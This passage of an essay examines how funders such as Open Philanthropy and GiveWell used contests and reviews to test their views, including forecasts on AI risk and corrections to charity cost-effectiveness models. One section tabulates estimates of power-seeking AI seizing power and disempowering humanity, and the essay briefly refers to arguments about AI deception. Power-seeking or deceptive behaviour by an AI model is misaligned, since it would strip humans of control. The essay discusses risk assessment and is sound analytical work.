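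One commenter feared the entrants' and judges' work would be wasted because nobody knew which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had mostly rejected. A researcher who wanted to develop Pope's argument about evolution, for example, could not tell from the announcement whether the judges had doubted Pope's premises or had accepted them but thought his conclusion unimportant.

Another reader was upset by the list of winners because it looked as if Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI just as the problem had become most urgent. The reader wanted the foundation to state its current views at the top of the announcement. The simplest form of the legitimacy account does not predict this reaction. Rewarding skeptics may have helped Open Philanthropy's reputation with outsiders, but it lost the foundation some goodwill among its allies. A sentence giving the judges'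 credences would have reassured the allies and answered the skeptics.

The separate $75,000 award to FRI was larger than any individual contest prize, but it added little to FRI's income. Nine months earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants for FRI's future research, or about $2.1 million a year. Those grants are better evidence that the foundation wanted to hear from forecasters. It committed the money after the tournament had ended but before FRI published the report, in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far below the foundation's own estimates.

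### Twelve reviewers and one report

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, provides the clearest record of how criticism affected one person's views. In a 2021 report, he broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects 12 of the reviews with his responses.

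The foundation's reviewers included skeptics. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put the overall probability at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares put it above 77%, almost four million times higher. Five reviewers gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith and seven gave lower ones, and the median was just under 3%. David Wallace, one of the academics most skeptical of the report's timelines, gave a 10% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by 2070, while an anonymous academic computer scientist gave more than 99%. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it published in the same form.

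The reviewers disagreed about whether Carlsmith's estimate was too high or too low. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, which was not close to their median. The reviewers who thought him too optimistic may have contributed to the change, but so may the rapid progress of AI.

### The superforecasters' version

The Future Fund then began a second review, which Open Philanthropy took over funding when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy reported that the contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment was worth $231,000, slightly more than all six contest prizes combined. Twenty-one superforecasters read the report and wrote reviews. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

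*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' medians with the estimates in Carlsmith's report. The wording of the premises is simplified here.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and understands its situation by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
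| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and causes at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It ends up disempowering humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives similar chances of at least $1 trillion in damage, 13.5% on his numbers and 10.4% on theirs. The two sides disagreed more about whether such a failure would grow until humans had lost control. Carlsmith put the chance at 40%, while the superforecasters thought people would nearly always stop it. They also doubted that losing control would necessarily be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith saw as a question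 more of ethics than of forecasting.

A funder could learn more from this than from the headline figures of 5% and 1%. A funder who accepted the superforecasters' view would still think alignment was difficult and expensive accidents fairly likely, and might give less to research on the most extreme scenarios and more to detecting and containing failures.

The superforecasters' estimates are not fully consistent, however. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. When asked a different question, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The 2.4% figure covers 130 more years and uses different definitions, and a product of medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. Even so, with results ranging from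 0.2% to 2.4%, Carlsmith has some reason not to treat 1% as a precise correction.

Beckstead's credence on a very similar question was 15%, and the Future Fund's rules offered $500,000 for an analysis that brought it down to 7%. If he had adopted the superforecasters' 6%, his credence would have crossed that threshold.

### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters' view, but not far. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and without persuasive arguments he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts, especially over such a long period. He also knew already that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

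He accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, since if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. But he had thought a lower estimate from them more likely, so it should move him much less than a higher one would have. Suppose, with invented figures, that he was at 10%, gave an 80% chance that they would come out below him, and would have risen to 18% if they had come out above. By the averaging rule, he should fall to 8% when they came out below (0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%).

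FRI's tournament had some influence too. Carlsmith wrote that the two projects, along with the views of markets and academic economists, had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that work by skeptics changed the mind of someone at Open Philanthropy, but the change was small and he did not give a new estimate. His only recorded change of more than a few percentage points was an increase, from 5% to over 10%.

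Carlsmith was responding to two different kinds of evidence. Between 2021 and 2023 he could watch AI systems improve, whereas the superforecasters offered opinions about a future nobody could observe. This difference weakens the suspicion that he accepted bad news about AI more readily than good news. The suspicion would be stronger if he had made a large change after worried reviewers gave their opinions and almost none after calm ones did.

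### Following the money

Open Philanthropy's AI spending is harder to connect to the prizes and reviews. The $330 million that Campos and Schiff counted is a cumulative total through 2023, the year of the contest, so it cannot show whether yearly grants rose or fell afterwards. The FRI grants, the superforecasters' review, the contest prizes and the separate award together came to about $6.8 million, equivalent to 2% of that total. The foundation could therefore pay for all of this without noticeably reducing its other AI grants.

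The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, did not abandon the field and is still Transformer's main funder. It also did not adopt an official estimate of AI timelines or the probability of doom that outsiders could track. Staff answering questions from job applicants said they were comparing AI grants with grants for preventing pandemics, and might occasionally survey senior staff to see how their views were distributed. Repeated, published surveys would show whether beliefs inside the foundation had changed between 2023 and 2026.

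Even complete spending figures could mislead. If a foundation's AI grants rose by half after a contest, the skeptics might seem to have had no effect, even if the foundation had planned to double them. Interest in AI also grew rapidly after 2022, which increased the number of people worth funding, so a foundation could become less worried about AI and still find more good projects to fund. The best financial evidence would be grantmakers' records of how much they had intended to spend, which criticism they read, and how it changed the amount.

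### Weak challenges and closed minds

The judges' views changed little after Open Philanthropy's contest. The judges may have been impossible to persuade, or they may have been open-minded but received weak essays. The essays may also have been good but made points the judges had already taken into account. By 2023 the panel had access to years of published argument and commissioned reviews, so a strong essay could easily have told them little that was new.

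The result does count against the hope that $225,000 and a public invitation would quickly turn up an argument that transformed the foundation's view of AI risk. If such an argument were easy to find, one of the 135 entrants would probably have found it. The result is weaker evidence about arguments that take years to develop or come from people who would never enter such a contest.

Since 2023, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so if the judges had changed their views more and come to expect AGI much later, their forecasts would probably look worse today. Faster progress does not support their views on catastrophe in the same way, because it does not show that Wheaton was wrong about deception or Cohen about imitation.

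The Future Fund's outside jury of superforecasters would have helped to show whether the fund kept its views because the challenges were weak or because it was closed-minded. If neither the fund nor the superforecasters had changed their views, the more likely explanation would have been that the arguments were weak or already familiar. If only the superforecasters had, the fund would have needed to explain why the same arguments hadn't persuaded it. Carlsmith's review comes closest to this test, but the superforecasters were forecasting for themselves, and nobody recorded how worried each of them was before reading his report, so their estimates might have been 1% all along.

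Open Philanthropy could have supplied the missing evidence with little effort by asking each judge to write down both credences before reading the 24 or more finalists and again after each one, then publishing the results without names. Readers would then have seen whether no essay changed the judges' credences much, or whether several did but in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out.

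## How far GiveWell's contest moved money

The AI funders reported little change in their views, and outsiders could not connect even that change to a grant. GiveWell's 2022 contest is easier to follow because GiveWell publishes the models it uses to rank charities. According to GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, most of these models depend on the size of a problem, how much of it a programme removes and what the programme costs. GiveWell compares the result with giving the same money to poor households as cash. In 2023 it generally looked for programmes that did at least ten times as much good as cash, or 10x.

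A critic who changes a number in one of these models can therefore change a grant. For example, GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Dispensers for Safe Water, which provides chlorine at rural water points in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. According to its *Answering some questions about water quality programs*, GiveWell made this recommendation after a long investigation and a significant change in its estimate of what water treatment achieves.

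### What the entries were expected to change

*Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand, 2022) invited people to find important mistakes in GiveWell's existing models. GiveWell received 49 entries, and one of its researchers logged 100 separate suggestions from them, noting whether GiveWell planned to follow up each one. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 to each of the other 39 entries. It also gave $20,000 for an earlier critique that had inspired the contest, which brought the total to $119,500.

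When GiveWell announced the winners in December 2022, it expected one winning entry to change its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water by "very roughly 5 to 10%". It thought money might shift between programmes, but that the contest was unlikely to add any charity to its recommended list or remove one.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present wrote the water entry, which mainly challenged how GiveWell estimated the number of child deaths that chlorine prevents. Trials can count deaths directly, but deaths are rare, so the results are noisy. Researchers can also estimate deaths indirectly from cases of diarrhoea, which are more common, but this takes more assumptions. GiveWell used the direct figure, capped at the highest value it considered plausible. For the Kenyan dispensers, the cap lowered the estimated fall in deaths from 6.1% to 5.6%. Romer and Romer Present calculated 8% from the direct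 evidence and 3.5% from the indirect evidence. They gave the indirect figure three-quarters of the weight because it was less noisy, and arrived at 4.6%.

*GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a blog post by a co-author of the trial analysis GiveWell had used, questioned that weighting. Under GiveWell's old rule, the two critics' own figures would have given 8%, about 40% above GiveWell's estimate instead of 18% below it. The critics had good reason to call the ceiling arbitrary, but the size and even the direction of the correction depended on what replaced the ceiling. The researcher who built GiveWell's model replied that the contest would probably lead GiveWell to change the model. GiveWell had also recommended funding for at least one new trial of chlorination and child deaths.

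A larger correction came from new field data, which suggested that fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers than GiveWell had assumed. Outside critics working from a spreadsheet could hardly have discovered this. GiveWell's *Lookback* lowered the estimate for the whole grant from 7x to 5x, a cut of nearly 30%, and the estimate of deaths prevented in 2022 and 2023 from 2,300 to about 1,900.

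### Why the highest estimate is often too high

The other first prize went to Noah Haber for *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022), which argues that GiveWell's ranking favours poorly studied programmes because it compares best guesses and ignores their uncertainty. This is a case of the "optimizer's curse", which Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

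Suppose a well-studied programme is worth 10x and its estimate is exactly right. Five poorly studied programmes are each worth 8x, but each estimate is equally likely to be 12x or 4x. These estimates are right on average, yet there is a 97% chance (31 in 32) that at least one is 12x. A funder that picks the highest estimate will nearly always choose a programme worth 8x over one worth 10x, and will believe it is getting 12x.

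Haber recommended running each model many times with different plausible inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and judging programmes by a low result, such as the 20th percentile. In the example, a programme estimated at 12x could really be 8x or 16x. A funder that used the lower figure would choose the well-studied programme.

A commenter named Karthik replied that errors seldom change the winner if a few programmes are far better than the rest. If programmes' true values followed a bell curve, one at the 99th percentile might be worth 4.5x and one at the 95th 3.5x, so a modest error could reverse their order. With a more lopsided distribution, they might be worth 17.5x and 7.5x, and only a huge error could reverse them. Haber answered that the bell curve made the explanation easier but the proposed rule did not depend on it. That answer did not show how often the ranking would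 be wrong. In a simple simulation in titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, the funder typically overestimated its top charity by about 25%, but that charity was the best slightly more than half the time and was usually in the top three otherwise. The curse may therefore inflate estimates of what a funder achieves more than it misdirects the money.

In December 2023, after taking a year to decide, GiveWell accepted that the problem was real but rejected Haber's rule. GiveWell already lowers figures that rest on weak evidence, cutting the measured effect of deworming on income by 87%, for instance, so a second penalty could go too far. If it had already reduced a noisy estimate from 15x to the programme's true value of 11x, taking off another four points would make that programme rank below the one worth 10x. For some programmes, the choice of rule matters a great deal. GiveWell's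 illustrative model of mosquito nets in Uganda gave a best guess of 18x, with a 25th percentile of 7x. Haber's rule would count those nets as 7x or less, though the figures for other programmes would fall too.

GiveWell conceded that it would probably never know which approach was better, since it rarely observes the true values. It kept ranking programmes by its best guesses and did not expect its grants to change much. By contrast, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, by another of the contest's prize-winners, argued that a formal adjustment could move funding away from New Incentives, which gives families in Nigeria cash incentives to vaccinate their children.

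The criticism led GiveWell to look for places where it had trusted noisy data. It found that it had cut its estimate of nets' benefit by 59% in Chad to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The test results behind these figures were so erratic that GiveWell thought it might have mistakenly directed money away from Chad, and it planned to fix the model.

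GiveWell also promised to publish ranges for important inputs and, for its top charities, for the final estimates. It began publishing checks that varied one input at a time. When someone later asked about the ranges for the final estimates, GiveWell admitted it had not added them and said it would. It still had no plan to base grants on them.

### The critique nobody had asked for

The critique that inspired the contest had a clearer effect on funding than either winning entry. *Deworming and decay*, published by the Happier Lives Institute in July 2022, examined GiveWell's assumption that treating children for worms raises their earnings by the same percentage every year for 40 years. The evidence came mainly from one trial in Kenya, where the gains shrank between follow-ups about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. The institute's researchers calculated a decline of about 12% a year,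 which would cut the total benefit by 60% and make nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended less than 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

GiveWell already knew about the decline but had never publicly explained why its model left it out. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that the decline deserved more weight but thought the critics had overstated its effect. The critics had started from the average of the three follow-ups and assumed a decline from there. But if the gains were shrinking, the early ones must have been above average, so the decline should have started from a higher point. The decline might also have been chance, because all the measurements were imprecise. Cohen expected to cut the estimate by 10% to 30%. If GiveWell had made that cut in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million.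 In February 2023 the Happier Lives Institute accepted that the higher starting point was reasonable.

Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, cut the estimated benefit of deworming by 10%. The total benefit, on GiveWell's scale for income, was 0.115 if the gains stayed constant and 0.093 if they declined. Cohen weighted the two possibilities equally, which gave 0.104. Joel McGuire, one of the critics, called this a clear improvement but pointed out that using the decline in the raw data would have meant a cut of 49%, so the answer depended heavily on judgement. He also found that GiveWell had misclassified one of the ten other studies it had used to decide what pattern to expect. GiveWell corrected the classification and kept the 10% cut.

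The change moved deworming in Lagos, Nigeria, from 9.9x to 8.9x, which was too low for funding. In most places it was not decisive. The programme in Kenya had stood at 38.3x, so a 10% cut would leave it far above the funding threshold. Criticism of this size can change a grant only when a programme is already close to that threshold.

The final cut was at the bottom of the range Cohen had expected, so the effect on past grants would probably have been nearer $2 million than $8 million. Moving $2 million from a programme at 8.9x to one at 10x would do as much extra good as giving the better programme another $220,000, which is 11 times the $20,000 GiveWell paid the critics. But the $2 million to $8 million range is GiveWell's own estimate of what it would have done differently, and no published figure shows how much money it has since moved because of the new estimate.

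### Iron, three years later

Akash Kulgod won an honourable mention for arguing that GiveWell overrated iron fortification in India, to which it had given about $9.5 million. His argument implied a value of about 4x instead of GiveWell's 9x. Much of it concerned the definition of anaemia. The World Health Organization's thresholds came from studies of mainly white populations in North America and Europe, and a 2021 study had proposed lower ones for India. The lower thresholds would reduce the share of Indians under 20 who count as anaemic from 44% to 25%.

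*A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification* (Martin, 2023) reported that GiveWell consulted three experts on iron and anaemia and kept its estimate unchanged. One expert suspected that the people in the 2021 study were not fully healthy, which could explain their low readings. GiveWell also noted that mild anaemia accounts for nearly half of anaemia cases in India but only 5% of the resulting disability. If the new thresholds mainly reclassified mild cases, they would barely affect the value of treatment. This is a substantial answer, though Martin acknowledged that GiveWell had relied heavily on its experts and had not spoken to the researchers who conducted the 2021 study.

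Funding continued, and in September 2024 GiveWell's *Nutrition International — Rice Fortification in India* put a new grant at 11x. That summer, four GiveWell staff had spent a week looking for weaknesses in its case for iron programmes. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* (2025) listed how common anaemia is in India among the issues that needed more attention. GiveWell stood by its decision to reject the earlier criticism, but said the question was complex enough that there might be other problems with how people measure anaemia. One expert had warned, for example, that squeezing a finger too hard can dilute the blood sample and make anaemia look more common.

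GiveWell guessed that resolving all the issues on its list would lead it to make $1 million to $10 million a year in grants it would otherwise have missed, and to withhold a similar amount it would otherwise have granted. It promised to report back in 2026. Kulgod's entry may have contributed to the review, but GiveWell gave other reasons for it, including plans to spend more on iron. GiveWell also admitted that it had chosen outside reviewers for their expertise in iron programmes and had not looked for skeptics.

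### Checking the working

Michael Plant, another of the deworming critics, was disappointed that the contest's rules excluded proposals for different programmes and "purely subjective arguments". He thought this meant GiveWell was asking people to "check your working" rather than to change its mind. His institute had argued for years that charities should be judged by how happy people say they are, and by that measure had found therapy for depression about nine times as cost-effective as cash. This broader challenge fell outside the contest, although GiveWell had paid the institute for correcting one of its models.

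Arjmand replied that narrow criticism was easier to compare and more likely to affect large funding decisions due at the end of that year. GiveWell was preparing a separate response on happiness measures but was behind schedule.

In the comments on *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* (Arjmand, 2022), a reader named Kevin Lacker made a similar complaint. He wanted GiveWell to consider whether economic growth does more good than health programmes, and whether charities prop up dictators by paying for services their governments would otherwise have to fund. Another commenter, Jason, thought the question about dictators was largely within the rules, because GiveWell's models usually adjust for displaced government spending. Testing the question about growth would require a specific growth programme and a convincing analysis of its costs and benefits, which would take far more than $20,000.

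Jason's reply is a good defence of leaving growth out of a small contest. It is less convincing against Plant, whose institute had already done years of research and was waiting for an answer. The rules left some room for disagreement about values, since two honourable mentions went to essays on how GiveWell weighs different benefits against each other. Still, a contest to find errors in existing models will mostly produce small corrections, so the small changes that followed are weak evidence that GiveWell's basic approach is sound.

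### What AI risk funding lacks

An AI funder that wanted to copy this contest would first need a cost-effectiveness model for entrants to criticise. Carlsmith's six premises cover only the size of the risk, not how much a particular grant would reduce it or how that reduction compares with the grant's cost. If a critic persuaded the funder that the risk was 10% lower, the funder would have no published formula for recalculating the value of funding a fellowship or a research lab.

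AI funders also have no public equivalent of the 10x bar, so outsiders cannot see which grants are close to losing their funding, as Lagos was. When a critic raises a doubt, GiveWell can pay for another trial or wait for the next survey of the Kenyan children, but AI funders have no comparable way to check a forecast of catastrophe.

Any funder could follow some of GiveWell's practices without any of this, by logging each suggestion it receives, saying how much it expects to change as a result, and later reporting what it did.

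## Who chooses the critics, the judges and the questions

GiveWell wrote the rules of its contest and decided which suggestions to follow up. The rules excluded the criticism that Plant most wanted to make. A funder with this much control seldom has to reject an unwelcome argument openly, because its choice of critics, judges or questions may keep the argument from coming up. Defenders and critics of paid criticism disagree most about control.

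### The 2022 criticism contest

The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest, whose premises Mowshowitz attacked, drew 341 entries, more than GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's contests combined. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) explained in *Announcing a contest* that the FTX Future Fund provided the prize money through a programme that let other people distribute its grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, helped run the contest.

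The judges asked how far an entry had changed their minds and looked for seven other qualities, including awareness of existing replies. The organisers said they might pay a further $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment", but nobody won it.

There were 13 judges at first, including the three organisers. Four of the 13 worked for CEA or sat on its board, and one was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. No judge could veto an entry, because the organisers thought vetoes would favour uncontroversial essays. Every entry got scores from at least two judges, but the judges cast only about 800 votes in total, so the results for many entries depended on just two people.

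The judges gave $120,000 to 31 entries. Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for two essays. In one, Bates rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model and criticised GiveWell for not showing how uncertain its results were. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when transformative AI might arrive by drawing comparisons with the brain and evolution. Lin argued that the AI designs of 2022 might never scale to AGI, and that nobody knew how to define a set of designs that would include one that could. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. In Gloor's view, everyone must meet a minimal moral standard but may decide for themselves what to do beyond it.

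Sempere's review of $200 million in grants from Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme won one of the seven $5,000 prizes. The judges praised Sempere for taking on such an important target but were disappointed that the analysis left out indirect effects. At least one judge thought that Sempere had speculated too much about the foundation's motives.

Sempere won another $1,000 for a private entry about an organisation that the judges did not name. They encouraged Sempere to publish it if the organisation had not dealt with its main claims within 12 months, so the critic could decide when to go public.

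Criticism of the contest's source of money did less well. One entry argued that the movement had a conflict of interest because it relied on donations from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, and that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably. It won nothing, though one judge later recommended it to readers. When the results came out, a commenter asked why nobody had examined whether part of Bankman-Fried's fortune came from fees on fraudulent schemes. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November.

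The entry's loss is weak evidence that the judges protected their funder, because about nine in ten entries lost, this one concerned influence and not fraud, and even the judge who recommended it disagreed with some of its claims. The organisers' advice may have mattered more. They warned entrants against criticising a particular person's actions or motives, especially without asking that person first. They wanted to prevent personal attacks, but in a movement that relied on a few donors, their advice also discouraged questions about where the money came from.

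### Counting the winners

In an article shared on the movement's forum (Vandaele, 2025, *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*), Bob Jacobs tried to count how many of the prizes went to criticism of effective altruism itself. Jacobs meant criticism that a skeptical outsider would make, or that might lead a member to consider leaving. Only four of the 31 winners seemed to qualify. Tyler Alterman described the harm of treating everything in life as a means to doing good, Nielsen described "EA judo", Abraham Rowe listed criticisms that somebody ought to write, and an author called Helen wrote about disillusionment with the movement. Jacobs left out Mowshowitz's essay because it was about the contest.

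The official list of winners roughly matches this count. The judges placed only Alterman and Nielsen under broad criticism of effective altruism, and put Rowe and Helen under criticism of how the movement works in practice. Together the four won $12,000, or 10% of the prize money.

A looser definition could add five more winners: Mowshowitz, Jan Kulveit on the harm that money can do, Elizabeth Van Nostrand on the neglect of vegan nutrition, Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer on the movement's habit of valuing each extra unit of resources separately, and Spencer Greenberg on a conflict between effective altruism and the view that there are no objective moral truths. That would bring the number to nine but raise the share of the money only to 14%, because each of the five prizes was $1,000.

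Counting Gloor's essay would make a larger difference, raising the share to 31%. One judge, who described their own views as left-leaning and non-consequentialist, said that anyone who took the essay seriously would have to rethink what doing good means. So the judges paid well for one challenge to a basic premise, but much less for criticism of the movement as an institution.

A count of winners cannot show bias without a similar count of losers. If about 13% of all entries criticised effective altruism itself, the four such winners Jacobs counted were a fair share. The organisers did not publish a list of the 60 or so finalists, but many entries are public, so somebody could still classify them.

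There are also reasons to expect few such entries. The left-leaning judge noticed that the movement's most vocal online critics had stayed away, and was not surprised, since people who want the movement to disappear have no reason to improve it. The preference for constructive criticism may also have played a part. One judge speculated that essays attacking basic assumptions seldom offered clear recommendations because doing either takes a lot of work. If so, an entrant with limited time would have done better to criticise a model than a basic assumption.

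### A critic who won three times

Bates also won prizes in GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's contests. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the judges had picked winners at random, someone who entered all three contests would have had only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of winning prizes in all of them (31/341 × 10/49 × 6/135).

Bates may be very good at criticism, or funders who like quantified arguments may prefer critics who like them too. Both explanations predict that Bates would keep winning, so the three prizes alone are weak evidence for one over the other.

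The work is some evidence of skill. An outside expert who assessed it for the 2022 judges called it a gift to GiveWell because rebuilding a complex model is slow and often thankless. Bates was also a relative outsider, who first asked on the movement's forum whether GiveWell's models were a fair example of its best work.

But Bates asked both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for much the same thing, to allow for uncertainty in their numbers. A funder can do this without questioning whether it should decide by calculation. The 2022 judges gave Bates their largest award even though they were not sure that the critique should change GiveWell's recommendations. Bates probably did better than other people who reviewed models because of skill, but the judges' taste helps to explain why a review of a model came first in a contest about a whole movement.

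The contest also relied heavily on a few people. Bates, Sempere and Plant wrote or co-wrote seven of the 31 winning entries. All three knew the funders' work in detail, which made their criticism more useful. But when so few people write so many of the winning entries, a funder could pay for many critiques and get the views of only a few critics.

### Open Philanthropy's part in the 2023 collaboration

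Open Philanthropy had several kinds of influence over FRI's 2023 collaboration, in which skeptics and concerned participants barely converged. To judge whether the foundation biased that result, we need to know which way each one pushed it.

First, the foundation paid for the project. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this on the first page of their report but omit the funder's role from their long list of limitations. FRI also stood to receive three years of funding from the foundation for its other research. An institute in that position might want to report that skeptics become more worried once they hear the arguments, which would please its funder, or that its search for cruxes works well enough to deserve more money, but FRI reported neither result.

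The foundation's staff also recommended concerned participants. FRI then searched more widely, including at research groups such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Staff would naturally suggest people who could argue its case well, which should have pushed the skeptics towards the foundation's view. They might also have favoured people with settled views, who would be less likely to move towards the skeptics. But the concerned participants held varied views, with starting forecasts ranging from 4% to 65%.

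Staff also recommended much of the skeptics' reading, including Karnofsky's essays. At least one of the experts who answered the skeptics' questions came from Open Philanthropy, and others came from Google DeepMind and a British government research agency. All of this should have made the skeptics more worried, so it cannot explain why their views hardly changed.

FRI chose the skeptics itself and looked for people who seemed collaborative, which probably made agreement more likely. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group FRI had given them as opponents, and only one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not.

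The choice of questions could have pushed the other way, towards lasting disagreement. FRI staff decided which of the proposed cruxes to use and who would judge the answers. One question was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030, as judged by experts the concerned team would choose. A skeptic has little reason to trust a panel that the other side picks, so this question probably mattered more to one camp than the other. FRI handled the definition of powerful AI better by leaving the decision to an existing panel of American economists.

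We cannot tell how much this affected the search for shared cruxes. It was a decision about one question's wording, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for it. But if other questions had similar problems, FRI may have underestimated how much future evidence could bring the camps together.

Some people with ties to the funder, including Karnofsky and Clancy, also commented on the report. So did Beckstead, who had worked on the Future Fund, and Sanders, one of the skeptics. Their comments could not change the forecasts, which FRI published, but they could affect what the report emphasised. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues write in their summary that many skeptics considered their own forecasts "worryingly high". They support this with five quotations from the 11 skeptics, and in one of them, the skeptic says only that AI could become very powerful. A funder of AI safety would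 welcome the claim, though there is no sign that any commenter requested it.

### Skeptics who did not take part

FRI recruited all its skeptics from the XPT, so they had already spent months putting probabilities on human extinction. People who think it makes little sense to estimate such probabilities were unlikely to be among them.

The linguist Emily Bender, for example, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal, and Bender thinks it was a marketing term from the start, which tied together unrelated problems and appealed to a funder. People now use it for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces or write text. If you asked someone with this view how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100, they might say that the question has no clear subject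 instead of giving a low probability such as 0.1%.

Bender's objection is somewhat weaker now that a single language model can do mathematics, write software and make forecasts, tasks that used to need separate systems. But Bender also criticises how the idea of AI guides where people put their money. A funder would be unlikely to hear that criticism in an exercise that begins with participants estimating a probability.

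The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a different part of the framing, the idea that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society.

Their more recent work shows that two camps can be a poor description of the range of opinion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who try to protect society mainly by slowing the technology down. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat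 existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they are trying to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster, whereas some enthusiasts ignore them and some skeptics cite them only as an obstacle.

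In FRI's collaboration, they would probably have agreed with the concerned participants about the pace of progress and with the skeptics about delays in using AI. Some of the skeptics had similar views. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% among the concerned participants.

Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with many AI safety funders about what to do. They see alignment as only one defence among many and think resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected. A funder that asked them only to estimate the risk would miss this advice, which could change its grants even if its own estimate stayed the same.

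Some critics choose not to take part. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. The left-leaning judge of the 2022 contest wanted more well-informed socialist and anarchist criticism. Inviting these critics may not be enough, since they may object to helping a wealthy foundation spend its money better. Without them, a funder hears mostly from skeptics who accept its question, and can easily conclude that the dispute is only about a number.

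### Four safeguards compared

A funder can give up some control in several ways, and each leaves it in charge of something else.

| Safeguard | What the funder gives up | What it can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judges | Deciding which criticism is best | The rules, the questions and whether to act |
| Neutral moderators | Steering the discussion | Who takes part and who pays the moderators |
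| Money passed through an independent body | Choosing critics, judges and questions | Whether the body gets another grant |
| A lasting post for a skeptic | Choosing what the skeptic works on, and when | Who gets the post |

Outside judges are the cheapest of these to add to a prize. The Future Fund had planned to use superforecasters, but Nielsen suggested a bolder option for the 2022 contest, a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Readers could then compare how the two panels scored the same entries. A high score for Bates from the hostile panel would be good evidence of skill, while a very low one would suggest that the original judges had rewarded a familiar style. Hostile judges have their own bias and might reward whatever embarrassed the movement most, so their scores would be more useful for comparison than for deciding who got the money.

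Neutral moderators matter more in a collaboration, where someone has to keep the discussion fair and choose what to test. Kahneman and Hertwig chose Mellers as their moderator together. FRI's moderators worked for an institute that one side's main funder supported, and they steered the calls as well as keeping them civil. Even with the same moderators, FRI could have let each camp choose half the questions, much as Kahneman and Hertwig each proposed an experiment. Both camps would also need to approve whoever judged the answers.

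Passing the money through another body could protect more of the process, but only if that body is independent of the funder. The Future Fund left the 2022 contest to other people, most of whom were already close to the movement. FRI ran the 2023 collaboration itself, but relied on its funder's staff to suggest participants and reading. A more independent body would recruit its own critics and either publish without asking the funder for comments or publish the comments too. It would also need to be funded in advance for long enough that one unwelcome report could not lose it the next grant. Such a body could still favour people whose careers the funder had built, as the second funder did in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

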